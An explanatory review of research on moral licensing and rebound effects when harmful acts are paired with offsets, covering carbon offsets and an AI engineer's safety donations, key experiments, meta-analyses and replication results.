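# Moral Licensing and Rebound Effects When Harmful Acts Are Paired with Offsets

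## What offsets, moral licensing and rebound are

People and organisations often pair a harmful act with a good one meant to make up for it. A household can keep using electricity and pay its electricity company a small surcharge on each unit, which the company spends on removing as much greenhouse gas as the household's electricity gave off. Customers of the Californian utility PG&E could do this from 2007. An engineer who makes an AI company's models more capable, and who worries about the dangers of such models, can stay in her job and pledge a tenth of her salary to AI safety research. Psychologists and economists have studied whether the good act changes how much of the harmful act people go on to do, mostly in settings closer to the household's than to the engineer's.

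### Offsets

An offset is a good act or payment made to cancel a particular harm by preventing or removing a similar harm elsewhere. Carbon offsets are the best-developed case. UC CIEE, a University of California energy institute, defines offset projects as ones that reduce greenhouse gas emissions or store carbon to compensate for emissions elsewhere. According to *An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market* (Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro, 2026), the voluntary market rests on the premise that one credit compensates for one tonne of emissions.

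An offset has to remedy the same kind of harm that was done. A traveller who flies and then gives to a food bank has done a good deed but has not offset the flight. The remedy also has to be something that would not have happened anyway. In *Does Absolution Promote Sin?*, a study of the PG&E scheme, Harding and Rapson (2018) call this nearly impossible to verify, since only the people running a project may know whether they would have gone ahead without the money.

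The engineer's gift fits the definition more loosely. Her job contributes to acceleration, meaning work or money that brings more capable AI systems sooner. Her gift is a safety donation, which is a gift to work meant to reduce the risks of AI, made by someone who also contributes to acceleration. Neither the harm from her job nor the benefit of her gift has a unit like the tonne, so nobody can check that one cancels the other. The gift is an offset because she intends it to cancel the harm. Safety-washing means presenting an activity as safer, or as contributing more to safety, than it is. It differs from an offset because some or all of the claimed good is missing.

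Whether an offset justifies the harm is an ethical question, separate from the behavioural question of whether pairing the two leads to more harm later than there would otherwise have been. An offset could fully justify one flight and still lead its buyer to take three more. The evidence from psychology and economics bears only on the behavioural question.

### Licensing, compensation and the order of the two acts

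Moral licensing is behaving worse after a good deed than one would have without it. If a man gives blood in the morning and cheats on his taxes in the afternoon, that isn't moral licensing if he would have cheated anyway. Behaving worse includes doing less good. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled the experiments on the effect and counted smaller gifts to charity alongside cheating and stealing, so part of the evidence concerns people giving less, which doesn't by itself show that they would do harm.

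*Moral Self-Licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) distinguishes two ways licensing may work. In the moral credits model, good deeds build up a balance that bad deeds draw down, as in a bank. The person still knows that the bad act is wrong, and the balance can run out. In the moral credentials model, good deeds change how the person interprets a later doubtful act, so that it no longer looks bad, and there is no balance to run out. The household might think "we have earned a warmer house" (credits) or "we are green people, so this can't be wasteful" (credentials).

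Good deeds can also have the opposite effect. Moral consistency is behaving better after a good deed, perhaps because the deed reminds people what they care about. Doing good after doing harm is moral compensation, which many psychologists call moral cleansing. Marcos, in *Moral Licensing*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the subject, sets out the combinations with a traveller who comes home and has to decide about the heating:

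| | Then heats sparingly | Then turns the heating up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Took the train instead of flying | Moral consistency | Moral licensing |
| Took the flight | Moral compensation | Consistency in doing harm |

Which category a person can fall into depends on which act came first. An offset bought before a flight can license the flight, while one bought afterwards compensates for harm already done and cannot make that flight longer. The household's arrangement and the engineer's monthly gift are ongoing, however, so a single payment can do both. The payment for March's electricity compensates for March's use and may license April's.

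Even for a single purchase, an offset may license harm that comes before it, because a good deed that people only expect to do can license them too. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which Khan and Dhar offered people a choice between a chocolate-chip cookie and a low-fat yogurt. People chose the cookie more often if they knew they would face the same choice a week later, and the analysis traced the difference to reduced guilt. Presumably they meant to have the yogurt next time. A traveller who plans to buy the offset after the trip could be licensed in much the same way.

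A household may join an offset scheme because it already expects to use more electricity and feels bad about it. Its consumption would then rise after enrolment even if the offset had no effect. Harding and Rapson concede that they cannot fully rule this out in their data, and the same doubt applies to any observational study of people who chose when to start offsetting.

### Rebound and backfire

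Licensing is something that happens in a person. Rebound is a quantity: the rise in a harmful activity caused by a measure meant to reduce or cancel its harm. The idea comes from energy economics, where the measure is usually a more efficient machine. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A better model should save 10 of them. If the owners respond to the cheaper cooling by running it more, and so use 1 extra kilowatt-hour, the rebound is 10 percent. Dütschke, Frondel and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Licensing*, write the general formula as

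rebound = (potential saving − actual saving) / potential saving.

At 100 percent rebound, the measure has not reduced total harm. Above 100 percent it has backfired, and total harm is higher than it would have been without the measure. Which effects count toward the total is a matter of choice. The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, includes changes in production and prices as well as in consumption, but only within the same jurisdiction as the measure.

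The same formula applies to offsets. If a household buys a fixed offset of 4 tonnes and then emits 1 tonne more than it otherwise would have, the rebound is 25 percent, and the purchase would backfire only if the household emitted more than 4 extra tonnes. The efficient air conditioner lowers its owners' electricity use before any rebound begins, so after a modest rebound they still use less than they used to. But an offset doesn't reduce the buyer's own emissions, so even a tiny rebound raises them above their starting point, while total emissions, counting the cancelled tonnes, may be much lower. A rise in the buyer's own emissions is therefore a sign of rebound, but it is little evidence of backfire by itself.

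How much a rebound matters also depends on whether the offset works and which activity increases. In *I Believe I Can Fly*, a conceptual paper on air travel, Kerner and Brudermann (2021) distinguish direct rebound (more flying) from indirect rebound (more of something else, such as a helicopter sightseeing trip at the resort). If travellers offset every flight and the offsets are reliable, extra flights add nothing to net emissions. If the offsets deliver only part of what the sellers claim, each extra flight adds to net emissions. The helicopter trip adds to them in either case because it isn't offset.

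Most rebound in energy economics happens because efficient machines are cheaper to run. Offsets cost money, so their price should slightly reduce consumption. Kerner and Brudermann call a flight with an offset "morally less expensive", and if people do fly more after offsetting, something like that must be the reason. Financial and moral causes can produce the same result. *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective* (2022) opens with two colleagues who buy electric bikes to replace their cars. One spends the money she saves on foreign travel. The other feels she has done her part and orders meat more often in the canteen. Both cases are rebound, but only the second is licensing. The paper therefore uses "rebound" for the outcome, "spillover" for the behavioural reaction and "moral licensing" for one mechanism behind it, since measuring a rebound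 does not show what caused it.

### Four routes from an offset to more harm

An offset could raise later harm by any of these routes:

- **Licence from one's own good deed:** having paid for the offset, a person feels secure enough in her own goodness to do things she would otherwise avoid.
- **Lower guilt cost:** the guilt cost is the discomfort a person feels per unit of harm caused, which acts like part of the price of the activity, and an offset that seems to cancel each unit removes that part of the price.
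- **Leniency from observers:** colleagues, customers or officials who know about the offset judge the harmful act less severely, so that doing more of it costs less in reputation.
- **Risk compensation:** people take more risk because an activity has become, or seems, safer, as a driver might corner faster on better tyres.

More than one of these can affect the same person, but it is useful to distinguish them because different measures would stop them.

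People can license themselves even when observers don't know about their earlier good deed. In an experiment cited by Merritt and colleagues, people who had shown themselves unprejudiced went on to make a more questionable choice, even when the person observing it knew nothing of their earlier behaviour. A worthless offset would presumably still license its buyer until she learned it was worthless. Merritt and colleagues think that people who see a good deed as a sign of commitment to a goal tend to keep going, while those who see it as progress towards the goal tend to ease off. If that holds for donations, the engineer is safer thinking of her pledge as an expression of her values than as progress towards making up for harm.

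Harding and Rapson argue that if the offset price is high enough, the financial incentive to save power will outweigh the effect of reduced guilt, and the household will use less. For people who felt no guilt to begin with, offsets should not increase power use by reducing guilt. This effect is also narrower than licensing. An offset for electricity gives the household no reason to feel less guilty about flying, although its members might still feel that they deserve a holiday.

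An anonymous gift earns no leniency from observers, and a gift they know about can make them harsher. Merritt and colleagues report a study by Effron and Monin in which people excused an executive's dubious conduct because of his good record, unless the conduct was blatantly wrong and in the same domain as his good deeds, in which case he looked like a hypocrite. This exception matters for offsets, which by definition address the same kind of harm as the act they are paired with. Observers are therefore likely to be lenient mainly when it is debatable whether the act is harmful at all. Few people dispute that flights emit carbon, but people do dispute whether speeding up AI is harmful, so observers probably have more room to excuse the engineer than the frequent flyer.

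None of these remedies would reduce risk compensation, which doesn't depend on conscience or an audience. An accurate sense of the remaining danger would limit it. If the activity really has become safer, people who do more of it are not making a mistake, and total harm may fall or rise depending on how much more they do. Risk compensation also requires that the good act change the risk of the activity itself. It is therefore a minor concern for households, since planting trees doesn't make a flight safer, but potentially a major one for engineers, since safety research might make an AI system safer to release.

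### Control groups, effect sizes and publication bias

Licensing is defined against what a person would have done without the good deed, so a study needs a control group of similar people, ideally assigned by chance, who did no good deed. Some experimenters ask the control group to recall something neutral, and others ask it to recall something bad. In a study by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin, which Merritt and colleagues describe, people who wrote about themselves in flattering terms gave the least to charity, and those who wrote about themselves in unflattering terms gave the most. The gap between those two groups mixes licensing with compensation, and separating them requires a neutral group.

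To compare experiments that measured different things, such as dollars given and answers faked, researchers convert each result into an effect size. The usual one, written d or g, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals typically differ. An effect of about 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium. Blanken and colleagues put the average licensing effect at 0.31, from 91 comparisons with 7,397 participants. If people's donations had a standard deviation of $10, that would mean giving about $3 less after a good deed. For bell-shaped data, it would also mean that the average person in the licensed group behaved worse than about 62 percent of the control group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

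The average effect of 0.31 in Blanken and colleagues' review may be too high because of publication bias. The review's comparisons had about 80 participants each, but an experimenter needs roughly 165 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Small studies of a modest effect mostly reach statistical significance when chance has exaggerated the result, so if journals prefer significant results, the published record will overstate the effect. Blanken and colleagues did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

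Unpublished studies can be large, too. Harding and Rapson mention that one of them worked with a major utility on an experiment that sent 50,000 letters urging customers to sign up for green power, using several well-documented persuasion techniques. No customers signed up, three wrote to complain, and the experiment was never published.

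## How a good deed can license a harmful one

Even if the average licensing effect is real, it doesn't explain why a good deed would make someone less restrained, and the reason affects what to expect from offsets. The two classic explanations are moral credits and moral credentials. They often predict the same behaviour, so following one person through several decisions helps to distinguish them.

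### One manager, three decisions

Merritt and colleagues illustrate the credentials model with the firing of a Black employee, which could stem from racism or from the employee's incompetence. Suppose the manager has hired and promoted many Black people over the years and is proud of it. She might now do any of these things:

- fire a Black salesman whose sales have dropped, while keeping a white one whose sales dropped nearly as much;
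- fire her best salesman because an important client doesn't want to deal with a Black man;
- pad her expenses claim.

The first act is ambiguous. The other two are plainly wrong, but only the firing to please the client contradicts her record on race.

On the credits account, the manager's good deeds have raised her moral self-image, her view of how moral she is. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) describe a level at which a person feels comfortably moral. Someone above it can lapse and still feel comfortable. The original theory set no limit on the kind of lapse, so enough credits would license even the firing to please the client. Later theorists, including Effron and Monin, extended the hypocrisy exception from observers to the person herself, arguing that she won't use her credits to excuse a blatant wrong in the same domain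 as her good deeds.

On the credentials account, the manager's record is evidence about her motives. She has shown that she isn't racist, so if she wants to fire the weak salesman, his sales must be the reason. Her record can license the firing only if the firing could have an innocent explanation and the record is relevant to that explanation.

| What the manager does | Moral credits | Moral credentials |
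| --- | --- | --- |
| Fires the weak salesman | Licence: she suspects it is unfair but feels she has earned some slack | Licence: she concludes that it is about sales |
| Fires her best salesman to please the client | No licence: she would be a hypocrite | No licence: there is no innocent reading |
| Pads her expenses | Licence, while the balance lasts | No licence: her hiring record has no bearing on it |

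An observer can't tell from the ambiguous firing alone whether moral credits or moral credentials licensed it. Merritt and colleagues suggest asking the manager what she thinks of it. If credits licensed it, she still thinks it was wrong and feels worse about herself afterwards. If credentials did, she feels no worse and can repeat it as long as each new case is also ambiguous, so credentials could in principle license far more harm over a long period. Both processes may also occur in the same person, and Ferguson and colleagues note that many researchers treat them as complementary.

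### The founding experiments

The credentials idea comes from *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001), in which 202 Princeton students took a short anonymous survey. Some judged whether five statements such as "Most women are not really smart" were right or wrong. Others judged the same statements with "some" in place of "most", which made them harder to reject. A control group saw no statements. As intended, the "most" group rejected more statements, averaging 4.15 out of five against 2.49 for the "some" group. Everyone then imagined running a cement company that needed someone to bargain with building foremen, and rated whether the job suited one gender better on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral and higher numbers favoured men.

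The group that had rejected the blatant statements averaged 4.8, against 4.3 for the "some" group and 4.5 for the control group. Only the men's answers differed in this way. Women's answers hardly varied, and Monin and Miller suspected that the statements had insulted the women. They also had 39 more men rate how ambiguous the statements were, without judging them right or wrong. Those men showed no effect, so the effect depended on rejecting the sexist statements and not just reading them.

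In the second experiment, 132 students chose among five applicants to a consulting firm. The strongest applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for the rest. The students then considered either the cement job or a post in a small-town police force whose officers were hostile to Black colleagues. Those whose strongest applicant had been a woman or a Black man leaned further towards a man or a white person for the new job than the other students did (4.8 against 4.4), and this time both women and men showed the effect.

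Choosing the best-qualified applicant is very weak evidence of whether someone is prejudiced. Monin and Miller compared it to tokenism, in which an organisation points to the few minority members it has hired as proof of its fairness. If people credit themselves this generously, the licence from a good deed needn't be proportional to the good it does, and a small or badly run offset might license as much harm as a good one.

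Monin and Miller also argued that credentials make people more comfortable acting on a wish they already have, without strengthening the wish. An offset that worked this way would not affect a traveller who did not want another trip. The experiments measured opinions about imaginary jobs, and the shifts were around half a point. FORRT's *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2024 attempt that found no consistent credential effect.

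In the best-known experiment in the credits tradition, participants wrote about themselves rather than doing a good deed. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009), in *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, proposed that people balance their sense of moral worth against the sacrifice that generosity requires. According to *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), they presented their study as one about handwriting. Participants copied nine words four times each, thought about each word for a few seconds, and then wrote a short story about themselves using all nine. The words were flattering, such as "fair" and "kind"; unflattering, such as "selfish"; or neutral. The experimenters then invited participants to give to a charity.

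The flattering-story group gave a fifth as much as the unflattering-story group, but only the comparison with the neutral group isolates licensing. The difference between the flattering-story and neutral groups was medium-sized (d = 0.62) but very uncertain, because each group had only 14 to 17 people. Plausible values ranged from slightly below zero to more than twice the estimate. Three larger studies tried to repeat the licensing result and failed.

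In another experiment, Sachdeva and colleagues had people write about someone else. The choice of words made no difference to how much they gave, so the original result seems to have come from a change in how people saw themselves. In a setting closer to offsets, participants imagined managing a factory whose industry had agreed to run costly filters against toxic gases 60 percent of the time, and said how often they would run theirs. Those who had written flattering stories again cooperated less.

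Mazar and Zhong (2010), in *Do Green Products Make Us Better People?*, came closest to studying an offset, because their participants shopped. They assigned 156 Toronto students to an online store with either mostly green or mostly conventional products. Half the students only rated the products. The other half filled a basket worth up to $25, knowing that one student in 25 would receive it. Each student then got $6 and could share it with an anonymous stranger. Among students who only rated products, the green-store group shared more ($2.12 against $1.59). Among those who shopped, the green-store group shared less ($1.76 against $2.18). This reversal was statistically significant, but the drop after green shopping was not significant by itself.

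The cheating experiment gave a clearer result. Ninety students shopped in either the green or the conventional store, then did 90 rounds of a task in which dots flashed up on either side of a line. They earned ten times as much for reporting more dots on the right as for reporting more on the left, whether or not the report was true. The right side had more dots in 40 percent of rounds. Conventional shoppers reported more dots on the right in 42.5 percent of rounds and green shoppers in 51.4 percent, which earned the green shoppers about 36 cents more. Participants then paid themselves from an envelope. On average, green shoppers took 56 cents too much and conventional shoppers took 8 cents too much.

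Mazar and Zhong explained this result with moral credentials, but the credits model fits better. Misreporting dots for money is plainly dishonest, and buying a green product beforehand doesn't make it look innocent. If the result is sound, green shopping gave people a general moral allowance, which they used for something unrelated to the environment. Ferguson and colleagues report that a later team failed to reproduce the result.

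### A licence that comes from other people

Both classic models explain licensing by what happens in a person's own mind, while a later account explains it by her relations with others. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, argue that a good reputation takes more effort to build than to keep. Once others think well of her, a person can save effort by behaving slightly worse without losing their good opinion. She needn't do this deliberately, because being watched is enough to trigger the concerns that normally protect a reputation.

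If so, the licence should not hold with an audience that didn't see the good deed. It should also cover only modest lapses, since a serious one would destroy the reputation it relies on. Monin and Miller's third experiment had already tested the first prediction. Some participants picked the Black star applicant for one experimenter and then answered the police question for a second one who didn't know about their choice. Their answers averaged 4.8, almost the same as the 4.9 from people who dealt with only one experimenter, while the group without credentials averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials reassure the person herself as well as her audience.

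But that experiment had 30 participants across all its groups, too few to show that two groups behave alike. Rotella and colleagues pooled 115 experiments and found much stronger licensing when other people observed the participants, and little sign of it when no one did, once they allowed for publication bias. Few of those experiments set out to test observation, so the ones with observers may differ from the others in other ways. Still, I would give the pooled result more weight than a comparison between two groups of about ten people.

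### Why a good deed can also bind

Moral consistency is the rival prediction. According to self-perception theory, people learn what they are like partly by observing their own behavior. Someone who gives to a charity concludes that she is the kind of person who gives, and then acts accordingly.

The main evidence comes from foot-in-the-door experiments, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. In the classic case, cited by Monin and Miller, people who had answered a brief telephone survey about household products were more willing to let five men spend two hours inspecting their home. In a moral example from Ferguson and colleagues, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood.

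Monin and Miller thought the two effects could be reconciled by looking at which act changes the meaning of the other. Someone who has helped when it was easy feels bound to help when it is hard, because refusing would make the earlier help look like fair-weather friendship. In their own experiments, the earlier act made a later, ambiguous one look innocent. They predicted that if the later act were more clearly prejudiced, the earlier one would constrain people instead of licensing them. The pooled evidence hasn't supported this so far, since Rotella and colleagues found no difference in licensing between ambiguous and unambiguous acts. However, their coders judged how ambiguous each act was, and participants may have seen it differently.

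Effron and Conway (2015) offer a broader rule, that licensing is most likely when a good deed shows people that they aren't immoral but doesn't lead them to see morality as central to who they are. Rejecting a crude insult to women would show only that they aren't immoral. Years of volunteering would probably also lead them to see morality as central, and so would tend to commit them to further good behavior.

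### The proposed conditions, applied to offsets

Most of the specific conditions in the literature fit this rule. The most intuitive is **sacrifice**. A deed that takes some sacrifice reveals more about the person who does it, so it should lead to consistency, while a deed that takes none should lead to licensing. The household's small electricity surcharge falls on the licensing side, and the engineer's tenth of her salary on the consistency side.

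An offset can also become so easy that people stop noticing it. In National Geographic's *Our moral thermostat*, Sachdeva suggests that selfless acts such as recycling lose their potential to license as they become routine, because they no longer feel like a sacrifice. Together with the evidence on costly deeds, this would make the licence strongest for deeds that people notice but don't find demanding, such as ticking a box at the airline checkout. A surcharge that a household agreed to years ago and never looks at would license little.

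Merritt and colleagues distinguished between seeing a good deed as progress toward a goal, which can license a harmful act, and seeing it as commitment to that goal. Susewind and Hoelzl later found the pattern that Merritt and colleagues had expected. Offsets invite people to think about progress because sellers count them in tonnes, and a buyer who has cancelled all her emissions has nothing left to do. Sachdeva makes the related point that people who have met their moral goals find it easier to relax their efforts, while those with loftier goals keep going. A buyer who aims to be carbon neutral can reach that goal in an afternoon, unlike one who aims to help end the use of fossil fuels.

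**Recency** also points towards licensing. Kristin Donnelly's (2024) slides on moral licensing summarise Conway and Peetz's finding that recent good deeds lead to licensing, while distant ones encourage consistency. Most offsets are recent because the buyer pays with each flight or monthly bill. The engineer's pledge is a mixed case, because her decision becomes more distant while her payments continue.

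Donnelly's slides report a similar contrast between concrete actions, which license, and abstract traits, which encourage consistency. Offsetting a tonne of carbon dioxide is a very concrete good deed. But Sachdeva and colleagues' experiment doesn't fit this contrast well, because writing about one's fairness and kindness concerns abstract traits, and it produced licensing. Ferguson and colleagues point out that Aquino and colleagues used the same kind of writing task and found that people became more generous.

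A cheap offset bought for each flight meets nearly every proposed condition for licensing, but the evidence for those conditions is thin. Mullen and Monin (2016), in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, reviewed the experiments and found almost none that showed both significant licensing under one condition and significant consistency under the other. Many also lacked a neutral group. Later evidence has weakened the case for recency. When Rotella and Barclay repeated Conway and Peetz's experiment in 2020, people who recalled a good deed gave more than those who recalled something neutral, the opposite of licensing. Ferguson and colleagues reviewed far more experiments and concluded that existing theories don't readily explain the overall pattern.

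### An offset names its own harm

In the laboratory, experimenters choose the good deed and usually try to make it look unrelated to what follows. Mazar and Zhong, for example, told their students that the shopping and the dots were separate tasks. But an offset buyer chooses the good deed herself, knows which harm it is for, and often buys it because of that harm. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar pattern, in which people who expected to turn down a Black job candidate first went out of their way to show that they weren't racist.

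The open link to a particular harm has different consequences under each account.

If good deeds earn moral credits, an offset's credit should be used up by the harm it is paired with. A traveller who pays to cancel 4 tonnes from a 4-tonne flight has no credit left, whereas one who gives the same sum to a food bank still has some. On a strict reading, the offset licenses only the flight it was bought for. People may not be that strict, given how much credit Monin and Miller's students seem to have taken for picking the best applicant. Credits also normally run out, but the traveller can buy a new offset for every new flight. Fear of hypocrisy should stop her from taking further flights without an offset, but it gives her no reason to avoid flights with one.

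The closest test of licensing within one domain comes from Eberling, Dütschke and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Licensing and Rebound Effects in the residential lighting area*. They asked 491 Germans which of ten activities they had done in the past three months. One group got easy environmental activities, such as sorting waste, to make them feel good about their record. A second got hard ones, such as eating only vegan food, and a control group got leisure activities. All of them then imagined that their lamp had broken and chose an LED that was darker than the old lamp, about as bright, or brighter. If the easy list had licensed them, more of that group than of the control group should have picked the brighter LED, which uses more electricity. Instead, 23.1 percent did, against 29.6 percent of the control group, and choices did not differ significantly across the groups. Nobody in the experiment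 had paid to cancel the lamp's emissions, so it tests the effect of a general environmental record more than that of an offset.

Under moral credentials, linking the good deed to the harm should weaken the licence, because someone who pays to cancel a harm admits that there is one. The traveller can no longer tell herself that the flight is harmless in itself, but she can still decide that the trip was necessary, and her record of taking the climate seriously may help her do so. The engineer has more room for interpretation, because people dispute whether her work is harmful at all. Her donations let her see herself as a careful person and conclude that her work must be careful too.

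Under the reputation account, an offset that nobody else knows about should license almost nothing. Telling people about it would give the traveller a licence with them, but it would also draw their attention to the flight, so she would have to keep her later flights consistent with what she had told them.

Consistency could lead the traveller either to fly less or to keep flying and buying offsets. If she reads her payment as a sign that she cares about the climate, she should fly less and agree more readily to larger climate requests. But she made the payment together with the flight, and self-perception theory applies to both actions. She may conclude that she is someone who flies and pays for it, and acting consistently with that would mean taking the next flight and buying the next offset.

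## How large the licensing effect is and when it appears

Blanken and colleagues' 2015 review found an average licensing effect of 0.31 standard deviations. To see what that means for an act people either commit or don't, suppose that 20 in 100 people would cheat on a task if they hadn't done a good deed first, and that the inclination to cheat follows a bell curve, with those 20 above some threshold. If a good deed shifts everyone up by 0.31 standard deviations, about 30 in 100 will cheat. A shift of 0.15 gives 24 in 100, and a shift of 0.05 gives 21. Most of the work since 2015 points to the lower end of that range, at least when nobody is watching.

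### Correcting for unpublished studies

Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017) pooled 106 effects and found an average of 0.32. This supports the earlier meta-analysis less than it seems to, because the two share many experiments. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, compared the two datasets and found errors. In the worst one, Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had entered Mazar and Zhong's cheating experiment twice, with effects of 3.2 and 3.5, when the correct figure was about 0.5. After fixing the errors and merging results from the same participants, Kuper and Bott had 76 effects, with an average of 0.27.

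That average was not corrected for publication bias. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had defended not correcting for it by calculating that it would take 4,531 unpublished studies to make their result nonsignificant. Kuper and Bott rejected the calculation because it assumes that the missing studies have an average effect of zero. If journals prefer results that show licensing, the missing studies should on average show the opposite effect, and far fewer of them would make the result nonsignificant.

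Kuper and Bott used two better methods, which gave different answers.

The regression method, PET-PEESE, uses the relation between a study's precision and its result. Without publication bias, small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect, so their average should match that of large studies. Publication bias raises the small studies' average. Kuper and Bott found this pattern when they fitted a line through the 76 effects. The line predicts an effect of about 0.25 for an experiment with 40 people in each group and about 0.04 for one with 500 in each group. Extending it to a study with no sampling error gives the corrected estimate of −0.05, with a margin of error from −0.26 to 0.16.

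The other method, a selection model, uses statistical significance rather than study size. It jointly estimates the average effect, how much the true effect varies between experiments, and how much less likely nonsignificant results are to become available to researchers. It chooses the values that best fit the available results. This gave a corrected effect of 0.18, with a margin from 0.06 to 0.29.

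The regression treats any link between small samples and large effects as bias, but the link can also arise because researchers who expect a small effect plan a bigger study to detect it. Kuper and Bott doubted this explanation, since nobody knew in advance which experiments would produce large effects, and several of the big studies were repeats of small ones. The regression can also overcorrect, especially if researchers tried several analyses and reported the best.

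The selection model's estimate depends on the significance cutoff. Kuper and Bott used the conventional 5 percent level, but some licensing researchers had counted weaker results as support. When Kuper and Bott moved the cutoff to allow for this, the estimated effect fell to about 0.05 or lower. They tried this only after seeing that the two methods disagreed, so the result is suggestive at best. They also showed by simulation that the model corrects too little when the analyst has to average several outcomes from one study, as they had done.

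Effects between 0.06 and 0.16 fit both methods. In the cheating example, 22 to 25 people in 100 would cheat instead of 20. Later replications have supported the regression's estimate in at least one other case, research on ego depletion (the idea that willpower runs out with use). The published average there was 0.62, the regression estimated roughly zero, and two large replication projects then found no effect.

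### Repeating the experiments

A large replication with a plan fixed in advance avoids most of these problems, because researchers report the result whichever way it comes out. The best result for licensing came from Many Labs 3, in which many research sites ran the same experiments. More than 3,100 people took part in its repeat of Monin and Miller's experiment on rejecting sexist statements. According to Ferguson and colleagues, the effect was real but much smaller than in the original study, at 0.15 compared with 0.87. In the cheating example, an effect of 0.87 would raise the number of cheats from 20 to 51 in 100, and an effect of 0.15 would raise it to 24.

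In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated Monin and Miller's other main experiment, in which participants first chose among job applicants. They analysed responses from 932 Americans recruited online. When the later question concerned ethnicity, the effect was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on which participants they excluded. When it concerned gender, the effect was negative (−0.50 to −0.38), meaning that people who first had the chance to hire a woman were less inclined to favour a man afterwards. Attitudes to sexism may have changed since 2001, but an effect that depends so heavily on the date and the topic is a poor basis for predicting what offset buyers will do.

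Chambers (2023), in *Revisiting moral licensing*, published the reviews of Xiao and colleagues' study plan, which were written before the team collected any data. One reviewer, Ethan Meyers, doubted that the original experiment had tested moral credentials. Monin and Miller had measured whether participants favoured a man or a white person, but not whether participants' credentials had changed how they saw that choice. The objection also applies to Many Labs 3 if it measured the same thing. Replicating the shift in answers would show that something licensed them, but not whether it was moral credentials.

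*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports failed replications of Sachdeva and colleagues' work in two laboratory studies with Dutch students (105 and 150 people) and an online study with 940 Americans. Combining them with the original studies gives an effect of 0.07, with a margin of error from −0.20 to 0.35. Between 44 and 56 percent of participants did not follow the instructions, for instance by writing their flattering story about somebody else. That might have hidden a real effect, but the result was the same when the replication team looked only at people who had written about themselves. Urban and colleagues failed to reproduce Mazar and Zhong's green-shopping result with 1,274 participants.

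A team that chooses which experiments to repeat could pick the weak ones. Donnelly and colleagues, whose slides from 2024 describe the broadest replication effort, therefore chose at random. They started from 224 articles, kept the licensing experiments that could run online, and had doctoral students at Berkeley each repeat one with 2.5 times the original sample. Some experiments tested two separate predictions, so there were 25 findings in all:

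| | Original studies | Replications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The effects were in the same direction as the originals in 16 of 25 cases (64 percent). If both directions were equally likely, 16 or more would match about one time in nine.

Donnelly and colleagues also calculated how likely the original experiments had been to reach significance. If each effect had been exactly as large as the original paper reported, the typical experiment would have had a 59 percent chance. With the effects found in the replications, the chance was 11 percent. The actual success rate of 73 percent is too high in either case, so unsuccessful experiments or analyses have probably gone unreported.

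The two licensing results both concerned wrongdoing. In one, people reported their income less honestly after earning it from a platform with a social purpose. In the other, which only just approached significance, people who recalled helping others were more willing to act immorally. The five consistency results concerned environmental behaviour and charitable giving. Ferguson and colleagues found the same split in a much larger set of experiments.

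### Harmful acts and missed chances to do good

Earlier reviewers had included only experiments whose authors predicted licensing, which excluded most of the evidence for consistency. Ferguson and colleagues instead looked for any experiment in which some people did, recalled or imagined a good deed while a control group did not, whatever the authors expected. They found 217 usable effects from 31,242 participants, in studies dating from 1972 to 2022. The overall average was 0.04, but it mixed opposite results. They also pooled 132 effects from experiments that started with a bad deed, with these results:

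| First act | What people could do next | Effects | Average | After correcting for missing studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good deed | Harm, such as cheating | 67 | 0.25 (licensing) | −0.04 or 0.00 |
| Good deed | Good, outside foot-in-the-door studies | 109 | 0.03 (no effect) | not tested |
| Small favour | A larger favour (foot-in-the-door) | 37 | −0.44 (consistency) | about −0.47 |
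| Bad deed | Good, such as giving or volunteering | 113 | 0.27 (compensation) | −0.01 or 0.12 |
| Bad deed | Further harm | 18 | −0.02 (no effect) | not tested |

Good deeds made people more likely to cheat or discriminate, but no less likely to give or help. Yet many of the best-known licensing results, including Sachdeva and colleagues' finding on donations, concern people giving less. Ferguson and colleagues tentatively suggest that people use a past good deed as an excuse to do something tempting. People have more reason to look for an excuse to cheat than to skip a donation, because cheating gains them something, while skipping a donation only saves money.

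The experiments most like offsets are the 22 in which the good deed and the later harmful act belonged to the same domain. Their average effect was also 0.25. This may not contradict the hypocrisy exception, which covers only blatant wrongs, because some of the 22 acts had possible innocent explanations, as when participants recommended a man for a job in a hostile workplace. When Ferguson and colleagues separated out the acts with no such explanation, only five effects remained. Their average was about zero, with a margin of roughly 0.4 either way, so fear of hypocrisy may still restrain people from committing blatant wrongs.

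The corrections reduce the licensing effect to zero even for harmful acts. Ferguson and colleagues don't take the corrected figures literally, because both methods can overcorrect when the experiments are small and their results vary widely. They treat 0.25 as an upper limit. Many Labs 3 also measured a harmful act, discrimination in favour of men for a job, and found an effect of 0.15 in a far larger sample than the others. An effect between zero and 0.15 seems the most reasonable guess for harmful acts in general.

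The foot-in-the-door effect is larger and remained after correction, but the evidence for it comes only from experiments with escalating requests for help. The typical study had only about 90 participants, and Ferguson and colleagues knew of no large replication. The effect suggests that someone who has bought an offset will be more willing to help when a climate charity asks for more, but it doesn't show that she will fly less.

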